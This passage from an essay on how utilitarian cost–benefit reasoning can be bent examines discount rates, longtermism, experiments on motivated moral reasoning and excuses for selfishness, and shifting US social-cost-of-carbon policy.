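Drupp and colleagues give Nordhaus's long-run rate as 4.5 per cent, which the equation yields if growth slows to 1.5 per cent. At Stern's rate, preventing 1,000,000 of damage 100 years from now is worth 249,000 today. At 4.5 per cent it is worth about 12,000, and at 5.5 per cent less than 5,000.

Pure time preference explains only about a third of the gap between 1.4 and 5.5, and the rest comes from η and g. Stern chose his values mainly on ethical grounds, and his 0.1 per cent was an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out rather than a preference for earlier people. Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people earn on investments. If money invested elsewhere would grow at 5 per cent, he could argue, a climate project that returns 2 per cent leaves future people poorer than they might have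 been. Stern's supporters can reply that nobody has promised to invest the money and give the proceeds to future people.

An advocate is less free to choose η than it first seems, because it appears both in this equation and in the comparison between the two incomes. With growth of 2 per cent and no pure time preference, an η of 0.5, which favours the richer person today, gives a discount rate of 1 per cent and so gives a lot of weight to future generations. An η of 2, which strongly favours the poorer person, gives a rate of 4 per cent, and the 1,000,000 is discounted to under 20,000. An advocate can avoid this constraint by using a different η for each purpose. That is not always a trick, since *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, quotes some economists who doubted that a single value suits every context.

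### Should later well-being count for less?

Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness, although effects on later people are less certain. Ramsey agreed, and in the same 1928 paper he called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. The Ramsey equation includes a term for this kind of discounting, which he thought should be zero.

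With a pure time preference (δ) of only 1 per cent a year, one death today counts for as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now. A government could therefore justify burying nuclear waste that it knew would kill 100 people in 2526, if doing so saved one person now. Politicians already have an incentive to leave costs to people who can't vote yet, and a positive δ gives them a respectable justification. The calculation is therefore open to abuse even when it doesn't give the future full weight.

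The main practical argument against a zero rate is that it seems to demand too much of people alive today. Suppose that savings always earn 4 per cent and that all of a society's income comes from them. By Ramsey's equation, its consumption should grow by (4 − δ) ÷ η per cent a year, and to achieve this the society must save a quarter of that number as a share of its income. With Stern's values:

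(4 − 0.1) ÷ 1 = 3.9 per cent growth, and 3.9 ÷ 4 = 97.5 per cent of income saved

The economist Partha Dasgupta made this criticism of Stern, since no generation would accept living on a fortieth of its income. Raising δ to 1.5 lowers the share of income saved to 62.5 per cent. Keeping the original δ and raising η to 2 lowers it further, to 49 per cent, because the people who benefit from the saving will be richer than those who do it. A utilitarian can therefore require much less saving without treating later people as less important.

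Another argument for a positive δ concerns infinite futures. If life goes on for ever and nobody discounts, a policy that brings 1 unit a year and a policy that brings 2 both have infinite totals, so adding up can't show that the second is better. A positive δ makes both totals finite, but this convenience is a weak reason to count a person's future suffering for less. It is also unnecessary if there is any steady chance of extinction, which makes the expected totals finite by itself.

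Nesje and colleagues collected other arguments from philosophers and economists. One economist wanted to defer somewhat to people's own preferences, and people are often impatient. That may be a reason to let them spend their own money early, but it doesn't obviously entitle them to discount somebody else's life. One philosopher thought it was acceptable, and in many contexts required, to give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us". This view abandons the impartiality that makes a theory utilitarian. It would also support a δ that falls to zero over a few generations, because a person's great-great-grandchildren are hardly nearer than strangers born a century later.

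### How far experts disagree

Defenders of utilitarian calculation can reply that analysts can't simply choose whatever discount rate they like, because they will have to explain a strange one to other experts. This check works better the more the experts agree. In a 2001 survey by the economist Martin Weitzman, more than 2,000 economists gave discount rates for climate projects ranging from −3 to 27 per cent.

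In 2014, Drupp and colleagues asked specialists what discount rate they would recommend for long-term public projects and what range of rates they would be comfortable recommending. The 185 who gave numbers recommended rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent. But 77 per cent found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent gave a range that overlapped with the interval from 1 to 3 per cent. Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent was acceptable to 58 per cent, and Nordhaus's 4.5 per cent to 31 per cent.

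They agreed less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent (the same as the British Treasury's figure) and the highest was 8 per cent. Many had reasons for their rates that the Ramsey equation leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural environments. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's values into the equation, the results averaged about 3.5 per cent, well above the experts' average recommendation of 2.3 per cent.

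Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. Only 29 replied and only 15 of them gave any numbers, so the results are much less secure. All but one found 2 per cent acceptable. Their median pure time preference was zero, lower than the economists', but they tended to choose a slightly higher η, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. For a climate model, Nesje and colleagues used a δ of 0.075 and an η of 1.25 for the median philosopher, and 0.5 and 1 for the median economist. If growth is 1.6 per cent, the Ramsey equation gives discount rates of 2.08 and 2.10 per cent. With either pair of values, the model estimated the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 at slightly more than $200.

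The range from 1 to 3 per cent still leaves room for argument, especially about distant benefits.

| Years until a benefit of 1,000,000 | Value today at 1% | Value today at 3% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 742,000 | 412,000 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 550,000 | 170,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 370,000 | 52,000 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 137,000 | 2,700 | 50 |
| 500 | 6,900 | 0.38 | 18,000 |

A project that would deliver the 1,000,000 in 100 years passes at every rate in the range if it costs less than 52,000 today, and fails at every rate if it costs more than 370,000. Between those costs, an advocate can decide whether it passes by choosing a rate within the range. The range still limits the advocate's choice, because if all the experts' individual recommendations were equally acceptable, the benefit could be worth anything from 73 to 1,000,000. But the policy that costs 100 and returns 2 a year remains disputed, because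 it eventually breaks even at 1 per cent and never quite does at 2.

An analyst who combines the experts' views must also choose whether to average their discount rates or the values those rates give. Suppose one expert favours 1 per cent and another 7. Averaging the rates gives 4 per cent, at which a benefit of 1,000,000 in 100 years counts as about 20,000. Averaging the two values of the benefit, 370,000 and 1,150, gives about 185,000, as if the rate were 1.7 per cent. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains the difference. People with high rates give the distant future almost no weight, so those with low rates determine nearly all of the average value. For the same reason, the combined rate falls as the horizon gets longer. Whether to combine views this way depends partly on whether the experts disagree about facts, such as future growth, or about values.

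Surveys give outsiders a benchmark for spotting unusual assumptions, but they can't prove that 2 per cent is right, and several respondents denied that economists have any special expertise in the ethics of discounting. *Meta-emulation* (2025) finds that published estimates of the cost of carbon assume a higher pure time preference than Drupp's experts recommended, which makes them $21 per tonne of carbon too low at the median. An official who relied on the published average might therefore understate the damage without having chosen a rate.

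### Longtermism as a very long horizon

The surveys covered discount rates for money. Much of the agreed 2 per cent reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, which is no reason to discount their lives. If a utilitarian counts lives directly and sets δ at zero, only the time horizon and the chance of extinction limit the total.

Longtermists choose a very long horizon. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money, the best options are those that are best for the far future, which might begin about 100 years from now. The paper starts from Sidgwick and Ramsey's view of time, as does *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley). It adds the factual claims that the future could contain an enormous number of people and that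 people today can affect it in lasting ways, for example by reducing the risk of extinction.

For comparison, they use malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To do as much good, $100 spent on preventing extinction would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.025 divided by the number of future lives.

| Future | Number of lives | Reduction in risk that matches $100 of bednets |
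|---|---|---|
| A million years on Earth | 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Settlement of the solar system | 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Settlement of the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸ |

Larger futures can determine the answer even if they are very unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number, while a 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves it. They think their conclusion is robust because it doesn't depend on the exact probabilities of the smaller futures. But this also means that someone can get a bigger total just by describing a bigger future and persuading others not to rule it out.

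A tiny pure time preference has an equally large effect in the other direction. The million-year future on Earth has about 100 million new lives a year. With a δ of 0.1 per cent, those lives count for at most 100 million ÷ 0.001, or 100 billion lives, which is a thousandth of the undiscounted total. A constant 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year would have much the same effect, since humanity would then last about 1,000 years on average. The largest totals therefore require the yearly risk to fall far below 0.1 per cent and stay there.

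*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* accepts that future people and reducing the risk of extinction matter, but objects to letting one very uncertain number dominate a decision. Its example compares a grant for malaria prevention in Nigeria with a grant to legal scholars drafting a model treaty on conflict over space settlement. The scholars may have no influence, but multiplying even a tiny chance of success by 10²⁴ future lives makes their project look better. At that number, it would be worth spending the entire yearly output of the United States to reduce the risk of extinction by about five in a quadrillion. The malaria charity can count deaths and change its methods if deaths don't fall, whereas the scholars may never find out whether they helped.

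People trying to reduce the risk of extinction may not even know whether they are doing good or harm. A system for deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but somebody could also use it to send an asteroid towards an enemy. If the first use lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion and the second raised it by two in a billion, the expected result would be a vast loss instead of a vast gain. No existing record could settle which number is larger, so an advocate who sounds sure can determine the verdict.

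Other critics compare the argument to Pascal's mugging. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, longtermists can reply that the probabilities they rely on may not be that small, and that the alternatives have drawbacks. The first reply works better for well-studied dangers than for the draft treaty.

The objection most relevant to misuse is that a long enough horizon makes any present harm look negligible. Masrani's *Against longtermism* attacks a passage that treats short-run effects as little more than tie-breakers. The danger increases if high stakes also weaken moral rules. *Staking our future* describes a principle on which limits such as the ban on harming innocent people tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. Greaves and MacAskill are more cautious in their 2021 paper. When they compare benefits, they set aside options that do net harm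 in the near future, and their argument about duty covers only cases where acting would not break a serious moral constraint. A deontologist can reject the claim that high stakes justify harm without disputing the arithmetic, but a utilitarian has to fall back on Chappell's point that such claims have a poor record.

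## Experiments on selective use of moral principles and measures

Experiments suggest that people often choose their moral reasoning to get the verdict they want, which a worked calculation cannot show even when it shows that a verdict depends on the discount rate. People switch moral principles, adjust their beliefs about consequences and find fault with charities when it suits them. Many of these effects are modest, and some shrank when other researchers repeated the experiments. The best-known study also shows people switching between consequentialism and deontology, not adjusting their consequentialist reasoning to suit themselves.

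### Chip and Tyrone

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose the principle that supports the verdict they like. They needed to vary a detail that people agree shouldn't matter, so they first asked 238 Californian students which facts about a victim should affect whether it is acceptable to harm that person for the greater good. Most said race and nationality were irrelevant (87 per cent for each), but only 38 per cent said age was. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers.

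Uhlmann and colleagues then gave 88 students a version of the footbridge dilemma in which a man pushes someone in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half the students read that the victim was Tyrone Payton and that his death saved members of the New York Philharmonic. The other half read that Chip Ellsworth III died to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The scenarios didn't mention race, but the names suggested that Payton was black and Ellsworth was white. The students rated whether the act was justified and moral. They also rated general statements, such as the claim that we should never violate the principle of not killing innocent people even if the result would be better. The researchers combined the answers into one score for consequentialism.

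Liberal students scored about 0.8 higher when the victim was Chip. The more conservative students gave almost the same answers in both versions, but many of them were probably moderates, because the sample leaned left.

A second experiment, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the victim's name. Someone stops an overcrowded lifeboat from sinking by throwing out an injured man who would have died anyway. Liberals again scored higher when he was named Chip, by about 0.4, and conservatives showed no reliable difference. When Uhlmann and colleagues asked the members of the public whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92 per cent said no.

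To test whether the liberals really believed that a black man's life should count for more, perhaps because of past injustice, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both footbridge stories, one after the other. Liberals who read about Tyrone first were less consequentialist than those who read about Chip first. But on the second story, 24 students gave exactly the same answers as on the first, and the rest changed theirs only slightly. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.98, and all 38 students said that race should not matter. They seem to have treated their principle as general, even though the first name they saw had influenced which principle they chose.

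This consistency could help or hinder someone who wants to exploit it. A critic can ask people to judge a parallel case before they know which side they want to win. But an advocate who presents a favourable case first can get people to apply its principle to a second case, where they would otherwise reject it.

The other two experiments were about the Iraq War. In one, 144 students read about military leaders who ordered an attack knowing, but not intending, that it might kill civilians. Conservatives were more willing to accept the leaders' consequentialist reasoning when Americans killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American ones, by about 0.7. Liberals showed no reliable difference. But the two versions swapped the attackers as well as the victims, so a conservative who expected an American victory to do more good than an insurgent one had a consequentialist reason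 to judge the attacks differently. That reason would not justify changing one's mind about whether killing innocents for the greater good is ever acceptable, but the score combined answers to that general question with judgments of the particular attack.

In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or words about multiculturalism. They then read one of the same war stories. When the victims were Iraqi, the patriotic group averaged 4.17 on the seven-point scale and the multicultural group 3.59. When the victims were American, the two groups did not differ reliably. The researchers tried to create the motive instead of relying on people's existing politics, which should make the result more convincing. But psychologists have struggled to reproduce several well-known effects of this sort of word game.

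There are also statistical reasons for caution. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Four of the paper's five main tests gave values between 0.03 and 0.05. Large studies of real effects usually produce many values well below that range, so the true effects may be weaker than estimated. The test in the study of 38 students also seems to have treated their 76 answers as independent. Since each student's second answer nearly repeated the first, counting each student once would probably make that result non-significant. Direct replications of the five experiments are hard to find.

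If the results hold, they are awkward for both sides of the argument about misuse. A liberal who objected to Tyrone's death applied deontology as selectively as one who accepted Chip's death applied consequentialism. The bias came from having both principles available. Someone firmly committed to either saving the greater number or never killing would have to give the same answer about Chip and Tyrone. Mill claimed this advantage for utilitarianism over moralities with several independent duties.

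### When disapproval changes beliefs about the facts

People can keep to one principle and still get the answer they want by changing what they believe about the consequences. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) found that the more people considered an act wrong in itself, the less likely they thought it was to do any good, both in invented dilemmas and on real political issues. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, one of their studies asked 1,567 visitors to a psychology website about four issues, including capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists.

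A small change in belief can remove a dilemma. Suppose Helen thinks it would be vile to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, and she puts the chance that his body would stop it at 10 per cent. Pushing him would then save an expected 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 lives and kill one person. Helen can refuse on consequentialist grounds and never has to decide whether she would kill one person to save several. If she put the chance above 20 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would exceed one, and she would have to decide whether to follow the calculation despite her disgust.

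A correlation between moral views and factual beliefs doesn't show that Helen's disgust came first, because a good consequentialist who learned that capital punishment deters nobody would also come to disapprove of it. Liu and Ditto therefore did an experiment, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan describes on the Cultural Cognition Project's website. They gave people moral arguments about capital punishment that did not appeal to its effects. The arguments changed people's beliefs about how well it deters crime. These arguments contained no evidence about deterrence, so the change is hard to justify.

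The pattern appeared across the political spectrum and was stronger among conservatives, though Liu and Ditto called the political differences modest. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, a later chapter by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, argued that this tendency to confuse what is right with what works makes political conflict worse, because groups with different values also come to believe different facts. *What is right is right*, by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, divided the process into three parts. People first come to see an issue as a moral one, then construct factual-sounding justifications for their view, and other people reinforce it.

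This means that opponents of a policy may unknowingly give biased estimates to a government that relies on cost–benefit analysis. Someone who objects to a flood wall because it would destroy an ancient churchyard may come to believe that the wall would not keep the water out. The council can then no longer weigh the churchyard against the flood risk, because the objection to losing the churchyard has already lowered the estimate of how much the wall would reduce that risk.

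### Charity ratings as an excuse

The studies of moral principles used imaginary victims. Economists have looked for similar behaviour with real money, usually in small amounts. Exley (2020), in *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give*, asked whether people judge a poorly rated charity more harshly when doing so lets them keep money for themselves.

It is hard to tell an excuse from a sincere concern about waste, because someone who cares about results should also give less to a badly run charity. Exley therefore had people make the same comparison twice, once with their own money at stake and once without. In one version, 200 online workers considered regional chapters of the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. They saw only each chapter's rating or the share of its budget spent on programmes.

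Suppose Greta values a $2 donation to the top-rated chapter as much as 40 cents for herself, and a $2 donation to a lower-rated chapter as much as $1 to the top-rated one. The donation to the lower-rated chapter should then be worth 20 cents to her. If she would give it up for only 10 cents, she is giving the chapter's poor rating more weight when she gains by it.

On average, the workers valued the lower-rated chapters 6 percentage points less when their own money was at stake. Those who had first compared charities only with each other lowered their valuations by 13 points once they could gain. Those who started with their own money at stake showed no significant difference, apparently because they kept judging the lower-rated chapters harshly when they no longer had anything to gain. People also stayed consistent with a biased first answer in the experiment with the two footbridge stories.

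In another version, Exley gave some of the workers a way to act on their concern about performance. They could redirect any donation from a lower-rated chapter to the top-rated one if they correctly counted the zeros in a series of 400 digits. This option did not noticeably reduce their use of ratings as an excuse. Of the workers who had it, 8 per cent got the count right and 61 per cent did not guess.

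Exley also gave 400 people 50 cents each to divide between themselves and the charity. Some learned that the experimenter would multiply their donation by three. Others learned that the experimenter would multiply it by five and then take off a 40 per cent processing fee, which comes to the same thing:

5 × (1 − 0.40) = 3

Across several levels, fees reduced giving by more than equivalent cuts in the multiplier did, and the extra reduction was 36 per cent of the average donation. In a follow-up where people divided money between the charity and a stranger, it was only 15 per cent. People therefore seem to dislike fees even when they have nothing to gain, and to dislike them more when they do. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because people may have valued the money at stake differently in the two experiments.

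People can find an excuse even in a fact they already know. In *The better is the enemy of the good*, Exley and Kessler (2017) offered nearly 1,600 people a series of choices that included donations to groups of Make-A-Wish chapters. Participants knew that any chapter not listed would get nothing. When the description also named a chapter that would get nothing, they were less likely to choose the donation, and the effect was 2.5 to 4 times as large when the alternative was money for themselves.

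A person who gives a charity's rating extra weight as an excuse to keep their money is misusing the rating much as a dishonest official misuses a utility function, though on a smaller scale. Their reasoning sounds like concern for doing the most good, but an honest utilitarian would also ask how much good the money would do if they kept it. This does not show that ratings reduce charitable giving overall, since they also help sincere donors choose better charities.

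Charities can also manipulate the measure. Mayo (2021), in *Navigating the Notches*, studied American tax records from 2002 to 2019 and star ratings from the website Charity Navigator. A rise from three stars to four was associated with a 6 per cent increase in donations. Suspiciously many charities scored just above the thresholds for an extra star, and Mayo attributes part of this to misreported expenses. If so, donors who relied on the ratings would have given some of their money to charities that misreported their expenses.

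### Which excuses held up

*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports replications of three earlier experiments on excuses for selfishness. The study of charity ratings was not among them, but one was an earlier experiment by Exley that used a similar method.

In the first, people chose between getting $6 while someone else got $1, and both getting $5. When they knew the amounts, only about a quarter took the $6. Other participants knew their own payoffs but had to click a button to see the other person's. Clicking was free, and it might have revealed that the selfish choice was also better for the other person, but many people didn't click. Among all the participants whose extra dollar would cost the other person $4, 63 per cent took it.

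Exley's earlier experiment tested whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. When the alternative was money for themselves, participants gave more weight to a small chance that a donation would not reach a charity.

The third study tested whether people change their beliefs about others to excuse taking from them. Each participant could take tokens from a partner, who could accept a side payment that made both players' tokens less valuable. The experimenters let some participants take up to eight tokens and others only two. Partners didn't know which limit applied, so the limit was not evidence of whether they had accepted the payment. Yet participants who could take more were more likely to believe that their partner had accepted it.

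| Excuse | What the figures measure | Original, percentage points | Replication, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not finding out how a choice affects others | Rise in the share choosing selfishly | 36 | 38 |
| A risk that the donation will fail | Fall in the value placed on a risky donation | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Believing that one's partner is corrupt | Rise in the share who believe it | 32.5 | 22.5 |
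| Believing that people in general are corrupt | Rise in the estimated share of corrupt people | 15.1 | 3.0 |

Only the first effect held at full strength. It is now much more secure, because the original finding was based on 35 people and the replication on 213. The effect of risk fell by about half but remained statistically significant. The effect on beliefs about a partner fell by about a third and narrowly missed significance, and the effect on beliefs about people in general disappeared. That last effect may have disappeared because Ahumada and colleagues had made it clearer that partners did not know how much anyone could take from them. People also don't need to think badly of everybody else to excuse taking tokens from one partner.

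Each excuse corresponds to an input in a utilitarian calculation, where people can leave out an effect, exaggerate a risk or adjust a probability. The most reliable excuse involved the least calculation, since people avoided finding out what their choice would do. This gives some support to defenders who say that calculation exposes what other reasoning leaves hidden. A rule that required people to state the effects on everyone would have forced them to click the button and find out, but it would have done less to stop them from giving a self-serving estimate of a partner's honesty.

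Ahumada and colleagues also found no sign that people who used one excuse were more likely to use another. If that is right, an organisation could not protect itself just by keeping its most dishonest members away from the calculations.

### Does consequentialist reasoning bend more easily?

Kahan thinks consequentialist reasoning is especially easy to bend toward a preferred conclusion. He counts Liu and Ditto's results as evidence for this, but accepts that the claim needs testing. Arguments about consequences often depend on uncertain predictions and disputed evidence, so people who want to avoid an unwelcome conclusion can usually find something to challenge. He adds that those who reason most carefully may be the most vulnerable, because they are better at manipulating evidence. An earlier study by Kahan and his colleagues found that people who understood science better were more divided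 along cultural lines about risks.

Their results support only half of it, because they show that moral disapproval can distort beliefs about consequences but don't measure how far people distort deontological reasoning. Deontologists need facts too, such as who made a promise, who is guilty and what somebody intended. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo discuss people who have evidence that a friend committed a crime but feel morally obliged to believe the friend is innocent. People in that position often believe what the obligation requires, and many think they should. A duty of loyalty changes their belief about guilt, much as disgust at execution changes a belief about deterrence.

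The experiments suggest that consequentialism is easier to misuse when the facts are disputed. In the story of Chip and Tyrone, the facts were fixed. One man would die and 100 people would live, so a consistent consequentialist had to give the same verdict whichever man was the victim. In the debate over capital punishment, people disagree about whether it deters murder, so two consistent consequentialists can reach opposite verdicts. An absolute ban on execution is harder to misuse because it doesn't depend on the deterrent effect, but it would also forbid executions if they saved many lives.

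None of these experiments directly compares reasoning from consequences with reasoning from duties. Researchers could adapt the story of Chip and Tyrone by leaving some of the facts uncertain and asking half the participants to argue only from consequences and the other half only from duties. If the victim's name changed the verdicts more in the first group, that would support Kahan. The original experiments can't answer this question because they used a single score, which counted every move away from consequentialism as a move towards deontology.

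### Whether audiences trust utilitarian arguments

Someone who misuses a utilitarian argument in public has to persuade other people. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) tested how people in 22 countries responded to such arguments during the Covid-19 pandemic, with a sample of 23,929 after exclusions. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, which made it harder for them to report only the results they liked.

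Participants read about leaders who took a utilitarian or a non-utilitarian position on one of five dilemmas. Three involved instrumental harm, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. The other two involved impartial beneficence, such as whether to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good or keep it for the country's own citizens. The distinction between instrumental harm and impartial beneficence comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Participants then rated their trust in the leader from 1 to 7.

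| Type of dilemma | Trust in the utilitarian leader | Trust in the non-utilitarian leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 | −1.60 |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 | +0.53 |

Leaders lost about three times as much trust by endorsing instrumental harm as they gained by endorsing impartial beneficence. The pattern appeared in all five dilemmas and held across countries.

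Participants also voted for a leader to control a real donation to the children's charity UNICEF, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. The estimated chance of choosing the utilitarian was 21 per cent after a dilemma about instrumental harm and 50 per cent after one about impartial beneficence, so the utilitarian neither lost nor gained votes by endorsing impartial beneficence. This result is less secure than the ratings because nearly half the participants misunderstood the voting task and were excluded from the analysis. A second planned analysis gave similar figures, 30 and 49 per cent, but missed its threshold for significance.

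If these results hold outside experiments, a politician who openly argues for sacrificing some people to save others will usually lose trust, which should discourage some misuse. But this also gives politicians a reason to hide the calculation, as Sidgwick thought utilitarians sometimes should, or to present a harmful policy as impartial kindness. The experiment measured how much people trusted the leaders and did not test how much of that trust was deserved.

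The penalty may also depend on the audience. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), participants played a game in which they could entrust up to ten credits to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount entrusted, and the partner could return some of it or none. Before each main round, participants learned how their partner would respond to a gas leak in a military hospital, where venting the gas would save a group of patients but harm a soldier in the next room.

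Participants who would vent the gas gave about 2.7 more credits to partners who would also vent it than to partners who refused. Participants who would not vent it gave about 1.5 more credits to partners who also refused than to partners who would vent it. Most participants favoured venting, so on average they trusted utilitarian partners more. This study also had a plan approved in advance, but it used variations on a single dilemma and excluded about a third of the 1,400 people recruited, mostly because they failed a question that may have been confusing. A smaller pilot study found the same preference for like-minded partners in two other dilemmas.

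Bostyn and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found distrust of utilitarians partly because they used dilemmas in which most people reject the sacrifice. The pandemic study adjusted for participants' own policy preferences, but an average adjustment can hide the opposite reactions of people who support and people who oppose a sacrifice. Public distrust of utilitarians may therefore do little to stop a bad utilitarian argument when the audience already wants its conclusion.

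## Government records: carbon, air pollution and lead in United States cost–benefit analysis

A government's cost–benefit analysis is evidence about how officials calculate in public, but only indirect evidence about utilitarianism, because it counts money instead of well-being and often leaves out effects abroad. It still depends on several of the same inputs as a utilitarian calculation, and United States agencies have published their analyses since the early 1980s. The official approach to carbon dioxide changed after each of the last three changes of party in the White House, each time in a way that suited the new president's policies. In 2025 the government stopped pricing climate damage in nearly all cases, and in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped pricing the harm from two major air pollutants. In 1985, by contrast, an analysis of lead in petrol helped push an administration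 that favoured deregulation towards a much stricter rule.

### The price of a ton of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. If a rule would prevent a million tons and the figure is $50, the agency adds $50 million to the rule's benefits. The EPA began to use such figures after a court ruling on fuel efficiency in 2008, and in 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to produce a consistent set. The Congressional Research Service gives these later values:

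| Published | Dollars per ton | Discount rate | Whose losses | Year of emission | Value of the dollar in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 2.5% | Worldwide | 2030 | 2007 |
| 2019 | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% | United States | not given | 2016 |
| 2021 | 89 | 2.5% | Worldwide | 2030 | 2020 |
| 2023 | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide | 2030 | 2020 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Inflation alone would raise the 2010 figure of $50 to about $61 in 2020 dollars. Most of the remaining rise to $89 came from newer models that the working group adopted in 2013, while Obama was still president. The year of emission also matters, because a ton emitted later adds to a hotter climate and harms a larger economy, so Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025) gives the Biden administration's range as $120 to $340, the range for a ton emitted in 2020.

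Newspaper comparisons often mix these bases. Friedman, in the New York Times, put the social cost of carbon at $42 under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden, and wrote that the cost "was adjusted for inflation and jumped to $190". Inflation alone would have raised $42 to only about $51. The rest of the increase came from new research and a lower discount rate.

Under Trump, excluding damage abroad and using a higher discount rate each greatly reduced the estimated cost of carbon emissions. His administration disbanded the working group in 2017 and kept similar models, but counted only damage to the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. At 3 per cent, the worldwide estimate that the Biden administration restored in 2021 was $62 for a ton emitted in 2030. The Trump administration's 2019 estimate at that rate was $8, or nearly $9 in the same dollars.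 If it also refers to emissions around 2030, excluding damage abroad divided the estimate by about seven. Raising the rate to 7 per cent then divided the result by about eight, though that number is imprecise because the estimates were rounded to whole dollars.

At a headline discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the 2023 estimate was $140, up from $89. Both figures count worldwide losses and use the same emission year and the same year's dollars, so the increase must come from newer research and methods. Lowering the rate to 1.5 per cent multiplied the 2023 estimate by 2.7.

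Changes of this size can easily reverse the result of a cost–benefit analysis. Suppose a rule costs $60 million and prevents a million tons of emissions in 2030. The 2019 figures put its benefits at only $1 million to $8 million, so it fails. It passes under the 2021 figure and the whole 2023 range, and barely passes under the 2010 figure adjusted for inflation.

A utilitarian has some freedom in choosing a discount rate but must count foreigners' losses, so an official who leaves them out has abandoned utilitarianism, not exploited a gap in it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended leaving them out on other grounds, arguing that a rule's domestic costs should be compared with its domestic benefits. Supporters of the worldwide figure reply that damage abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut their own emissions in return. Opponents doubt that other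 countries would fully reciprocate.

### The instruction to stop

On 5 May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly required it. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), he expected the cases that needed a dollar figure to be "few to none". He told agencies not to price emissions even if a court ruling required them to count the tons. If an appeals court demanded a price, they were to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow a court's reasoning in other cases.

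Clark's reason was uncertainty, and he listed eight sources of it, including future population growth, new technology, the right discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. He argued that dollar figures this uncertain would mislead the public and distort decisions when officials weighed them against more concrete costs. Critics of longtermism similarly object to letting one very uncertain number dominate a decision.

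But an uncertain loss still has an expected value. If an official thought a ton of carbon dioxide had a 90 per cent chance of doing no damage and a 10 per cent chance of doing $190 worth, the expected damage would be $19. Leaving the figure blank adds nothing to the total, so it has the same effect as entering zero, which is below even the lowest estimate from Trump's first term. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped to develop the official figure, told Friedman that a policy can assume climate change will have no impacts, "but that does not make it so".

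The instruction soon affected a major decision. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that when the EPA proposed in June to repeal carbon limits for power plants, its analysis put no price on the extra climate damage.

### Circular A-4 and its reviewers

The discount rates come from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. The office's default rate was once 10 per cent and fell to 7 in 1992, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Under the 2003 circular, agencies were to use both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate represented how households trade consumption now against consumption later, and the higher one represented the average return on private investment, which a regulation might displace. Agencies were also to focus on effects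 on United States citizens and residents and to report any others separately.

In April 2023 the Biden administration proposed a single default discount rate of 1.7 per cent, based on government bond yields. The final version, in November, raised it to 2 per cent. It also let agencies use a worldwide total as their main result in some cases, and give more weight to gains and losses of people with low incomes. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, note that the final version applied to new proposals from March 2024 but to all final rules only from 1 January 2025. The Trump administration brought back the 2003 version within weeks.

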